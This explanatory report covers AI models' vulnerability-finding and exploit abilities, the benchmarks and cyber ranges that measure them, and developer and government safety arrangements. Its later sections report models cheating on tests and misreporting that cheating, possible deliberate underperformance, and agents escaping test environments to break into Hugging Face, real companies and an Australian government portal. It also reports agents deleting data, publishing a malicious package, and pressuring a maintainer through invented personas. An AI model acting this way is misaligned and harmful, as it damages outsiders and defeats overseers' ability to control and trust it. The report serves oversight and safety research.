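# AI models that find software vulnerabilities: developers' safety research and cooperation with regulators

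## Why models that find software flaws call for action by their developers

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, have become good at finding security flaws in software, and the strongest can also write attacks that use those flaws. Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The same model can help a hospital's technicians repair their systems or help a criminal gang break into them. Frontier developers, the companies that train some of the most capable AI models, are the first to learn what a new model can do, so what they do with that head start matters to everyone who depends on software.

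### One flaw, from discovery to fix

Suppose a free software library called Pixfold opens picture files for thousands of websites, including a hospital's patient portal. Pixfold reserves 200 bytes of memory for a picture's caption, then copies the caption in without checking its length. Ordinary captions fit, but a 5,000-byte caption runs past the end of the reserved space and overwrites whatever the computer had stored next to it.

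That missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone break its security. It does no harm until somebody writes an exploit, which is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability to gain access or cause damage. Here the exploit would be a picture whose caption puts bytes where they make the hospital's server run the attacker's commands.

In March a researcher notices the missing check. The volunteers who maintain Pixfold do not know about it, so it is a zero-day, a vulnerability that the maintainers do not yet know of or have not yet fixed. If the researcher described it publicly, attackers and maintainers would learn of it at the same time. Most researchers prefer coordinated disclosure: they report the flaw privately and publish the details only after a fix or an agreed period. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini,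 Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives Anthropic's limit as 90 days plus a further 45.

On 4 May the maintainers release a patch, a change to the code that removes the flaw. The patch adds one line that rejects any caption longer than 200 bytes. Anyone who compares the old and new versions of Pixfold can see from that line exactly what kind of file to send. The hospital installs updates on the first of each month, so it keeps running the old version for four more weeks. During that time it is at greater risk than in April, when only a handful of people knew of the flaw, because any attacker can now learn of it from the patch. Security specialists call a vulnerability at this stage an N-day.

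Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, showed how little effort it takes to learn about a flaw from its published fix. On 25 March 2026, the makers of OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, published a fix for a flaw that Mythos Preview had found. They explained in a one-sentence notice that certain malformed network packets could crash the system. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) started from that notice and used a standard tool that dates every line of a program. He found the new check among lines that were about 27 years old. He did this out of curiosity, but an attacker would begin the same way.

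Once attackers know where a flaw was, they still need to write a working exploit. This used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks, which helped protect slow updaters like the hospital. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known flaws from 2024 and 2025 in Linux, the system that runs most of the world's servers. The model picked 40 that it judged usable and tried to write an exploit for each, and more than half of the attempts succeeded. One of the exploits took half a day and cost under $1,000. The test was easier than working from a fresh patch, because in a few cases the model referred to attack write-ups that other people had already published. But Carlini and colleagues also report exploits of similar complexity for previously unknown flaws, and they urge software users to install updates much faster.

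### Why the same search serves both sides

A defender and an attacker looking for the missing check in Pixfold do the same work until they find it. In tests by Carlini and colleagues, the model received a program with its source code, on a computer cut off from the internet, and a short instruction to find a vulnerability. It read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to test the guess and wrote a report with a demonstration exploit. None of these steps depends on who owns the software. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which may come from a programmer about to repair the code or from an intruder who has copied it from someone else. The two differ in what they do with the results, which the model cannot observe. Specialists call the ability to find vulnerabilities "dual-use" because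 it serves both defence and attack.

Defenders also want exploits, because an exploit shows how bad a flaw is, which helps maintainers sort through large numbers of reports. A developer that lets its model find flaws but not write exploits would withhold that help. For example, Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system for servers. Carlini and colleagues say they might have dismissed the flaw after reading the code, because FreeBSD has a built-in protection against overflows of this type. The model's exploit showed that the protection did not cover that stretch of code and that a stranger on the internet could take complete control of the machine.

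A developer also cannot simply leave this ability out. Carlini and colleagues state that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to attack software, and that the skill came with general gains in coding, reasoning and working unaided. The Pixfold case suggests why the skills are linked. To repair the caption bug, a model has to notice that a file might hold 5,000 bytes and work out what those bytes would overwrite. An attacker has to do the same, so a model that could not do this would also be a worse programmer.

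This is a company's account of its own training, which outsiders cannot check directly, but some independent measurements fit it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that its estimates of progress in cyber tasks were consistent with estimates for ordinary software engineering by METR, a nonprofit research group, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The match is only suggestive, because two abilities can rise together for separate reasons.

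A model can be better at finding flaws than at exploiting them, but that gap can close quickly. In March 2026 Anthropic still described its model Claude Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. In one experiment, Carlini and colleagues had models write exploits for flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs web pages' code, with some of the browser's outer defences removed. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview, announced in April, produced 181 working exploits. A developer that had relied on the gap in its planning would have had about a month to adjust.

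It is unclear whether attackers or defenders will gain more from these models. Carlini and colleagues compare them to fuzzers, programs that feed software random input until it breaks. People feared that fuzzers would help attackers, and they did, but the makers of important free software now routinely use them to protect it. The researchers expect language models to follow the same path after a rough transition. The comparison is encouraging but loose, since a fuzzer only finds the crash and a human expert still has to write the exploit. Much depends on whether systems such as a hospital's server are fixed before attackers can exploit them.

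### What developers control and what governments have

Some measures are available only to the developer. The company decides how to train the model, which requests it should refuse, who gets an account, and which version they may use. It keeps the logs, where misuse may show up before any victim notices an intrusion. It also sets the release date, and until then outsiders know only what the company chooses to show them about the model.

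However careful a company is, it lacks the intelligence services' knowledge of which foreign groups are preparing attacks, and on what. It also cannot make a hospital install a patch or make a rival hold back a similar model. Holding back its own model allows time for repairs, but how much time depends on its competitors. Anthropic expected abilities like those of Mythos Preview to spread soon, possibly beyond "actors who are committed to deploying them safely". Two months earlier, OpenAI had predicted that many capable models would soon be widely available, including open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision.

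Governments hold classified knowledge about threats, can pass and enforce laws, and can deal with every company at once, but they need access from developers to learn what a model can do before its release. Developers, in turn, need people with security clearance to judge whether the results matter for national security. Five public bodies handle most of this cooperation on the government side.

- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers and leads the government's unclassified evaluations.
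- The National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency for signals intelligence, runs the classified side: under Executive Order 14409, printed in the Federal Register (2026), its director determines which models count as "covered frontier models" because of their cyber capability.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps to protect US civilian networks and critical infrastructure, and the same order gives it a part in a new clearinghouse for AI and cybersecurity, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains.
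- AISI has tracked the cyber abilities of AI models since 2023 and works with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre.
- The European Commission, the executive body of the European Union, enforces the EU's AI Act against the providers of general-purpose models.

CAISI now appears under a longer name in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The new name comes from President Trump's campaign to replace the term AI with "Super Intelligence", described in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026). Agreements and assessments from before the change use the older name.

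Besides testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks, the centre has orders to compare American models with those of adversaries and to guard US companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. A developer that works with it is therefore dealing with a trade advocate as well as a tester. The American arrangements are also voluntary. The executive order sets up a channel for showing models to the government before release, but the law firm Latham & Watkins stresses in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* that developers may decline to use it and that the order creates no licensing regime.

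### Early promises, and the model of April 2026

Companies promised much of this before their models were capable enough for the promises to matter. In July 2023, seven of them (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments at the White House. In *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (White House, 2023), they agreed to have their systems tested before release, partly by independent experts, for risks including cybersecurity, and to share information on managing risks with governments and one another. Analysts at CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, pointed out that the commitments mentioning particular systems applied only to models more powerful overall than the best then in existence.

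The best models of 2023 were poor at hacking. OpenAI hired security experts to test GPT-4, its leading model that year. It wrote in the model's system card, a public report on its abilities and risks, that GPT-4 could explain some vulnerabilities in short pieces of code but "performed poorly at building exploits".

The second round of commitments came at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. Sixteen companies, this time including firms from China and the United Arab Emirates, agreed to publish frameworks for measuring severe risks and to state the thresholds at which those risks would become intolerable. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) records their promise to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company would set its own thresholds, with advice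 from governments "as appropriate". Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, welcomed the agreement and said regulation would have to accompany it.

One day before the summit, the AI Security Institute (AISI) had published test results for five public models in *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*. The tests used security puzzles that require breaking into a small system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The best models solved more than half of the 83 puzzles written for high-school students but made little progress on the 12 written for university students. The signatories' promise to withhold dangerous models therefore did not require them to withhold any for its hacking ability that month.

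AI models have quickly become better at cyber tasks. They completed just over 10% of the AI Security Institute's apprentice-level tasks in early 2024 and about half by the time of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In 2025, the institute tested the first model that could complete a task meant for people with more than ten years' experience.

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to release the model generally. It would give selected companies and maintainers of important software access for defensive work through Project Glasswing. Anthropic wanted to offer models this capable to everyone eventually, but first needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. Anthropic made this decision itself, while in talks with US officials, and it resembled what the Seoul signatories had promised.

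Outsiders had reason to be wary of the announcement. Over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so Anthropic could not publish the details others needed to check them. Willison remarked that calling a model too dangerous to release is a good way to create excitement about it, but he thought the caution was justified, partly because people with no stake in Anthropic were seeing the same change. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who helps maintain Linux, said that AI-written security reports had gone from obvious rubbish to real findings within about a month, and Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, was spending hours a day on them. The AI Security Institute then ran its own tests. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model could carry out multi-step attacks on poorly defended networks, work that would take professionals days. The institute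 could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended networks, because its simulated ones had no defenders.

Washington continued to favour voluntary commitments even after that. Leong (2026) reported in *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* that technology executives returned to the White House in September 2026 to sign another voluntary framework.

A developer training such a model has to act on the promises, roughly in this order. It measures how much of a cyberattack the model can carry out, and keeps those tests from reaching other people's computers. It builds safeguards against misuse, rates the ways they fail, and decides which users may have a version with fewer restrictions. The flaws the model has found need reporting and fixing at a pace maintainers can handle, and research money can go towards software that is harder to attack. Government testers need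 access early enough for their findings to change the release. If a government then restricts the model, the developer has to respond while customers are already relying on it. Legal duties and outside inspection continue for as long as the model is in use.

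## Measuring what a model can do in a cyberattack

An intruder who wants a hospital's patient records has to get into its network, find out what is on it, steal passwords, move from machine to machine and copy the data out. A model that is good at one of these steps may still fail at another and be unable to carry out the attack. Developers and government testers cannot try a model on a real hospital, so they use substitute tests. Some of these take little computing and test a single skill many times. More realistic tests cover more of the attack, but each attempt takes so much computing that testers make only a few.

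### Security puzzles

The puzzles AISI set in 2024 were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must retrieve a piece of text hidden in a small system. A program can check whether the model has retrieved it, so the puzzles are easy to run and the scores are hard to dispute.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) sorts its puzzles into four levels, from "technical non-expert" to "expert". No model could solve the expert puzzles before April 2025. In April 2026, AISI ran Mythos Preview through them five times, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Tokens are the word fragments a model reads and writes, and their number is the usual measure of how much computing a task takes. The model succeeded 73% of the time.

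A model's score on security puzzles is weak evidence of whether it can carry out a whole attack. A puzzle tests one or two skills, and the solver knows it contains a weakness because somebody put one there. An intruder on a real network must link dozens of steps, often over days, without knowing whether a weakness exists.

### Real flaws in real software

Other tests use flaws that programmers made by accident. One of them, ExploitBench, contains 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The model receives the flawed code, a short description and the patch, and has to build an exploit. A grading program checks for 16 achievements, from reaching the flawed code to running commands of the attacker's choice, so the score also shows where a model gets stuck. Every model Anthropic ran could reach or trigger the flaws, but only models since Claude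 Opus 4.6 got further.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 100%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that this score may be inflated because Astra had probably read about many of the flaws during training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used one it remembered from 2024. OpenAI therefore built a second version of the test from flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-days, but noze's *GPT-6 Astra* puts its score on the newer flaws at 39%. The score may have dropped partly because the newer flaws were harder and partly because Astra could no longer rely on remembered answers.

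ExploitBench measures how well a model exploits a flaw that someone else has found. Finding flaws is harder to measure. When the research group Epoch AI gathered the public evidence on Mythos Preview in June 2026, the best models were already near the top score on every public test it found for discovering flaws in source code. Its report, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), instead used counts of real-world vulnerabilities. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on record was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May.

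The flaws found with Mythos Preview suggest that it is much better at finding them than older models. But Anthropic had also offered partners up to $100 million in free use of the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much searching. The program curl is a useful check because its maintainers had already examined it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model was clearly better at exploiting flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend (range 3 to 13), but left open how much better it was at finding them.

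Tests on source code also miss flaws that come from how people set up a system. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, the security company XBOW found that taking away access to a running copy of the software hurt Mythos Preview's performance more than taking away the source code did.

The most demanding tests in this group contain no planted vulnerabilities and may have no solution. In FrontierCyber, from the security company Irregular, a model gets current software or hardware and a goal, such as reading data it should not be able to read. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. It solved none of the seven in the top class, "Elite", and Irregular saw no successful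 attack on a target with all its usual protections switched on.

OpenAI's own experts got a more alarming result when they set Astra to attack a widely used browser and an operating system. They supervised it for safety but gave it no hints. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours. The experts then noticed that this copy lacked some of the public release's protections, and Astra needed 12 more hours to defeat those. Astra took control of the operating system within 12 hours.

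Differences between the tests help reconcile the two findings. OpenAI tried two targets and gave Astra web access and up to 64 helper agents, while Irregular spread its effort over 226 challenges and kept the model off the internet. Companies also have no common definition of "hardened". The more cautious reading for a developer is that a well-funded attacker who concentrates on one target may get further than a broad benchmark suggests.

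### Simulated networks

A cyber range is a simulated network in which a person or an AI agent attempts a multi-step attack. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a company network. The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to taking over the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

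A second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an industrial control system. Mythos Preview failed there at first because it got stuck among the ordinary office computers, so the failure is little evidence of how well it can attack industrial equipment.

A few weeks later AISI tested a newer version of the same model. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower", which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. Anthropic's partners were using the newer version, so AISI's first report described a weaker model than the one in use. A developer that gives testers an early version should expect to repeat the tests on the final one.

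It is tempting to read the step from 3 to 6 as a doubling of ability, but ten attempts are too few for that. The Wilson interval gives the range of true success rates that fit a small sample reasonably well. For a success share *p* in *n* attempts, the 95% interval is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

With *p* = 0.3 and *n* = 10, this comes to (0.492 ± 0.343) / 1.384, or about 11% to 60%.

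| Model | Range | Attempts completed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, earlier version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |

The intervals for the two versions overlap widely. If the nine successes were assigned at random among the twenty attempts, the two groups of ten would differ by three or more successes about 37% of the time. The newer version may well be better, and its success on "Cooling Tower" also suggests this, but the score on "The Last Ones" alone cannot establish it. Even a model that fails all ten attempts could have a true success rate of up to 28%, so a developer could not use ten failures alone to show that its model is incapable of a task.

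Besides having no defenders, AISI's ranges are easy to attack in other ways. The networks are small, the model starts with a foothold inside, and it is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore limits its conclusion to small, weakly defended company networks that the attacker has already entered.

Newer models have not clearly overcome that limit. Irregular separately tests the ability to evade detection, without which it is much harder to attack a monitored network. Astra succeeded 52% of the time on these tests, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%, although Astra scored 100% in simulated network attacks and in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

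The autumn models are well ahead of the spring models on attacks with many stages. In Irregular's CyScenarioBench, a set of ten such attacks, Astra succeeded in 59% of attempts and solved nine of the ten at least once. Epoch AI lists success rates of 29% for Mythos Preview and 37% for its successor, Mythos 5. In September, Anthropic reported that the next version, Mythos 5.1, matched or beat Mythos 5 across its internal cyber tests. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 followed in November with further gains in finding vulnerabilities.

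### How much a model helps a person

AISI, OpenAI and Irregular all obtained these results with models working alone. A developer also needs to know how much more damage a person could do with the model than without it. A controlled trial would measure this directly. Researchers would randomly assign people to attempt the same task with the model or with ordinary tools, then compare how many succeed and how long they take. The trial would reveal problems that tests of the model alone miss, such as a beginner being unable to tell when the model's advice is wrong. But it would need many participants at each skill level, and a new model might be released before it ended.

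Companies can instead estimate how much AI would help an attacker. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises them to write out specific attacks stage by stage and look for the bottlenecks where an attacker would gain most from AI. Google DeepMind studied several high-impact attacks this way, working with specialists to estimate the cost of each step and then judging how far foreseeable AI could lower it. This method can identify a model that does nothing new but makes an expensive attack cheap, though the results depend on the specialists' guesses.

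Tests in which a model works alone may understate what a skilled person could do with it. OpenAI notes that in most AI-assisted security research, a human points the model at promising code and stops it from following dead ends. OpenAI's experts deliberately did not do this with Astra, so an experienced attacker using Astra might have got into the browser in much less than 41 hours.

### How fast the ability is growing

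AISI tracks progress over time by converting its puzzle results into a "time horizon", the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability. A task's length is the time a human expert would take to complete it. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of its tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It gives each model up to 2.5 million tokens per task, fits a curve of success against task length, and finds the length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that was 16 minutes.

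Plotting the leading models' horizons against their release dates gives a growth rate. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon doubled every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, when models that reason at length before answering first appeared. The revision raised the estimated annual growth from a factor of about 2.8 to about 5.9. A 16-minute horizon would reach about 45 minutes in a year at the older rate and 94 minutes at the newer one.

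The February figure is fairly robust. Leaving out any single model moves it only between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and METR's results for ordinary software tasks give 4.2 months. Peters (2025) had already estimated roughly five months in June 2025, using five different benchmarks. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed far above the earlier trend. AISI does not know whether they began a faster one, partly because its tasks are no longer hard enough to show this. Only six of them take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt.

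The token limit also affects the measured horizon. AISI set a low limit so that it could compare old models with new ones, but models need more tokens for tasks that take people longer, so a low limit cuts off the hardest tasks first. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifted the best models' horizon from about 2 hours to about 14 and made the past year's trend about 60% steeper. The 14-hour figure is partly extrapolated, since a few weeks earlier AISI had put the longest task in the set at 12 hours. But models clearly do better with a higher limit, and "The Last Ones" confirms this, since no model finished that range with less than 30 million tokens.

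A developer that tests a model on a small token budget can declare it safe when an attacker willing to spend more tokens could use it to do harm. AISI recommends reporting a curve of success against tokens spent. If the curve is still rising where the test stops, the score is only a lower bound on the model's ability. Such curves are expensive to produce. A full evaluation in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* needs five runs on each of 107 tasks, with a budget of 50 million tokens per run, or nearly 27 billion tokens in all.

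The growth rate also affects how long a developer's lead lasts. In mid-2026 AISI found that the best open-weight models performed about as well in cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI cautions against using these figures to predict how soon open-weight models will match Mythos Preview.

### Exhausted tests, cheating and models that notice the test

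When the best models solve nearly every task in a test, their scores no longer show which model is more capable. Testers call this saturation, and it has happened quickly with cyber tests. For this reason, OpenAI has dropped CVE-Bench, which tests attacks on web applications, and its own capture-the-flag set.

The highest achievable score on a test can also be well below 100%. In ExploitGym, models try to turn hundreds of real vulnerabilities into attacks that run the attacker's code, but its creators told Epoch AI that this is possible for only 60–70% of the vulnerabilities. A perfect model would therefore score about 65%, and a reader who didn't know this might think it could still improve a lot.

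Some models score too high because they cheat. AISI counts as cheating any action that breaks a test's rules or goes outside its scope, such as searching the internet for the solution or breaking into the software that runs the test. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked tried to cheat at least sometimes without being prompted. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder. Asking the models afterwards did not help much, because their answers often left out the cheating or described it as allowed. AISI manually reviews the records of its published tests and believes that no undetected cheating has raised the scores, but a developer close to a release date may not want to take the time to do this. Some attempts also reach real systems outside the test, which makes them a safety problem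 too.

A model might also score too low on purpose, but it would first have to notice that it was being tested. Models can learn a lot about their surroundings. When AISI put an open-source agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, the agent worked out the institute's name and a staff member's identity. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

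OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that, in experiments where OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform on purpose without being caught. OpenAI did not report that Astra did this unprompted in the cyber tests. The possibility matters most when interpreting low scores. A model cannot complete a 32-step attack by pretending, so a genuine success is good evidence of ability even if the model suspects it is being tested. A failure could mean that the model lacked the skill, had too few tokens, refused to help, or underperformed on purpose.

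### Company thresholds and what crossing them triggers

Developers use these results to decide whether a model has crossed a danger threshold in their safety frameworks. OpenAI published the first version of its framework in December 2023, five months before the Seoul signatories promised to publish such frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes an emerging consensus on such thresholds among the forum's members. However, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic still differ on what they measure and on what they must do when a model crosses a threshold.

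OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for cyber, High and Critical. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find zero-days of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and write working exploits for them, with no human help.
- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, which was still in development, had reached Critical, its highest threshold. OpenAI moved testing into isolated environments, encrypted the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and monitored everything the model did as an agent. It also paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the stricter rules. Four weeks later,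 it confirmed that Astra was Critical and released it to the public with stronger safeguards. OpenAI can therefore still release a model that crosses its highest threshold, but under different conditions.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "critical capability levels", with a lower alert threshold that gives the company time to react. A model that reaches the alert threshold gets a closer assessment and a response plan. One that reaches the critical level needs adequate protection for its weights and, before outside release, a safety case (a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable). According to ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' policies, Gemini 3.1 Pro has reached the cyber alert threshold but not the critical level.

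For misuse risks such as cyberattacks, Google DeepMind's framework requires the deployment safeguards only for outside release, whereas OpenAI's required safeguards for Astra even inside the company. Google DeepMind's framework also lets it consider what rivals already offer, because releasing a model adds little risk if a similar one is publicly available with few safeguards. This is reasonable for each company on its own, but it means the least careful developer can lead the others to weaken their safeguards.

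Anthropic relies more on judgement. The recent threshold changes in its *Risk Report* concern the automation of AI research and new biological and chemical weapons, and the company reports its cyber results separately. Withholding Mythos Preview, its best-known decision on cyber risk, was a judgement call that its policy did not require, as the blogger Rathod (2026) points out. This lets Anthropic act before anyone has agreed on a definition, but outsiders have no written threshold to check its next decision against. The US government does have a threshold, the NSA's for covered frontier models, but it is classified, so the public cannot check it either.

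## Running cyber tests without harming outsiders

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model could break into the hospital from the Pixfold example. It builds a copy of the patient portal on its own computers and tells the model to steal a marked file. It switches off the usual safeguards, because otherwise the model would refuse or a filter would stop it, and the test would show only that the safeguards work. A real attacker would also download tools and look up known flaws, so the developer is tempted to allow internet access as well. With that access, the model could reach real hospitals while under orders to break into one, and only the limits of the test network and the model's own restraint would protect them.

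In the two weeks from 21 July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that models under test had acted against real people or organisations.

### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

OpenAI was running the exploit-writing benchmark ExploitGym on several models with reduced safeguards, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release. The test computers had no direct internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents nevertheless got online in July and coordinated through messages that nobody had meant them to exchange. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test.

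The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also gained full control of a cluster of computers in OpenAI's research network, but OpenAI's customer data was not affected. A week after its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) added that the agents had also got into four accounts on four other services.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did, stopped it and made it public on 16 July. An alert at OpenAI on 19 July led investigators to the agents. They connected the agents to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July, and OpenAI announced this the next day. An OpenAI team had already seen agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May, about eight weeks earlier, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant this was. On 24 July, Fortune (2026) reported that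 AI executives were demanding more details. OpenAI promised a technical report without giving a date and published it on 26 August.

Much of the trouble came from tasks that the models could not solve. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and before the incident OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages. Most of the agents already had the right answer by cheating, but they had read that the public version of the test also checks how a model reached its answer. Many kept attacking Hugging Face to satisfy that check. OpenAI's version did not include it, so the attack did not raise their scores. A few agents declined to take part and wrote that the activity was unethical. One other agent hesitated to run unauthorised code, but did so after another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead.

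### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations on 23 July after finding evidence that Claude models had reached the internet, according to CRN's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*. A week later, it disclosed three incidents. The models had been attempting capture-the-flag puzzles built by an outside partner, again without the safeguards that protect public versions. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner.

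Claude Opus 4.7 was told to attack a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. In four runs it attacked the real company, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records. An unreleased research model broke into the accounts of unrelated third parties and stopped when it identified them as real. Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model then entered a real security company's database.

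Anthropic found these cases by searching about 141,000 stored transcripts, but the search missed some. In August, Anthropic staff gathering records for METR discovered a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into third parties' systems. It had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other case as severe. It has notified everyone affected.

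Anthropic also had to correct its explanation. In July it wrote that the models had apparently attacked real systems because they mistook them for part of the simulation. Its researchers tested this by restarting Mythos 5 from points partway through the run and editing the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model acknowledged a greater chance of harm, but its actions hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that saw single outputs from the run, without the history, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic now calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

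Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but assumed it was a permitted target. It attacked significantly less often when researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack. None of the original instructions stated which systems the models could attack. A list of permitted targets might have stopped Opus 4.7, but the experiments give less reason to think it would have stopped Mythos 5.

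### Open internet access at AISI

AISI deliberately gave seven models internet access in a test comparing an existing cyber range with a new one. The developers' cyber classifiers, separate models that flag or block prohibited requests and answers, were switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. These rates are a poor basis for comparing the models because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions online, and later agents found and used them.

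In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people to press the project's maintainer into accepting the code, but the maintainer refused. The agent also sent real people messages meant to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run harmful code. AISI found no resulting harm, although in several cases only an alert human had prevented harm.

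The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic, and staff ended all the runs within an hour. Later that day they cut off everyone's access to the models and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. AISI published its report on 4 August. By then it had told GitHub, which hosts the project, and worked with the company to remove what the agent had left there.

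AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools. It considered the risk acceptable with earlier models and admits that it did not reconsider this soon enough. It also had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task look impossible within the rules, much like the unsolved tasks in ExploitGym. The faulty prompt explains only part of the behaviour, because agents also strayed in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

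### OpenAI's autumn disclosures and pause

An agent can also harm outsiders when nobody has asked it to attack anything. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines for an internal project broke into a portal run by Services Australia, a government agency. TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026) reports that OpenAI took three months to disclose this. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that the portal held Medicare data, but the agent did not access individuals' medical records. OpenAI apologised on 29 September and acknowledged it should have told the government sooner. Three days later, ABC News published *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026).

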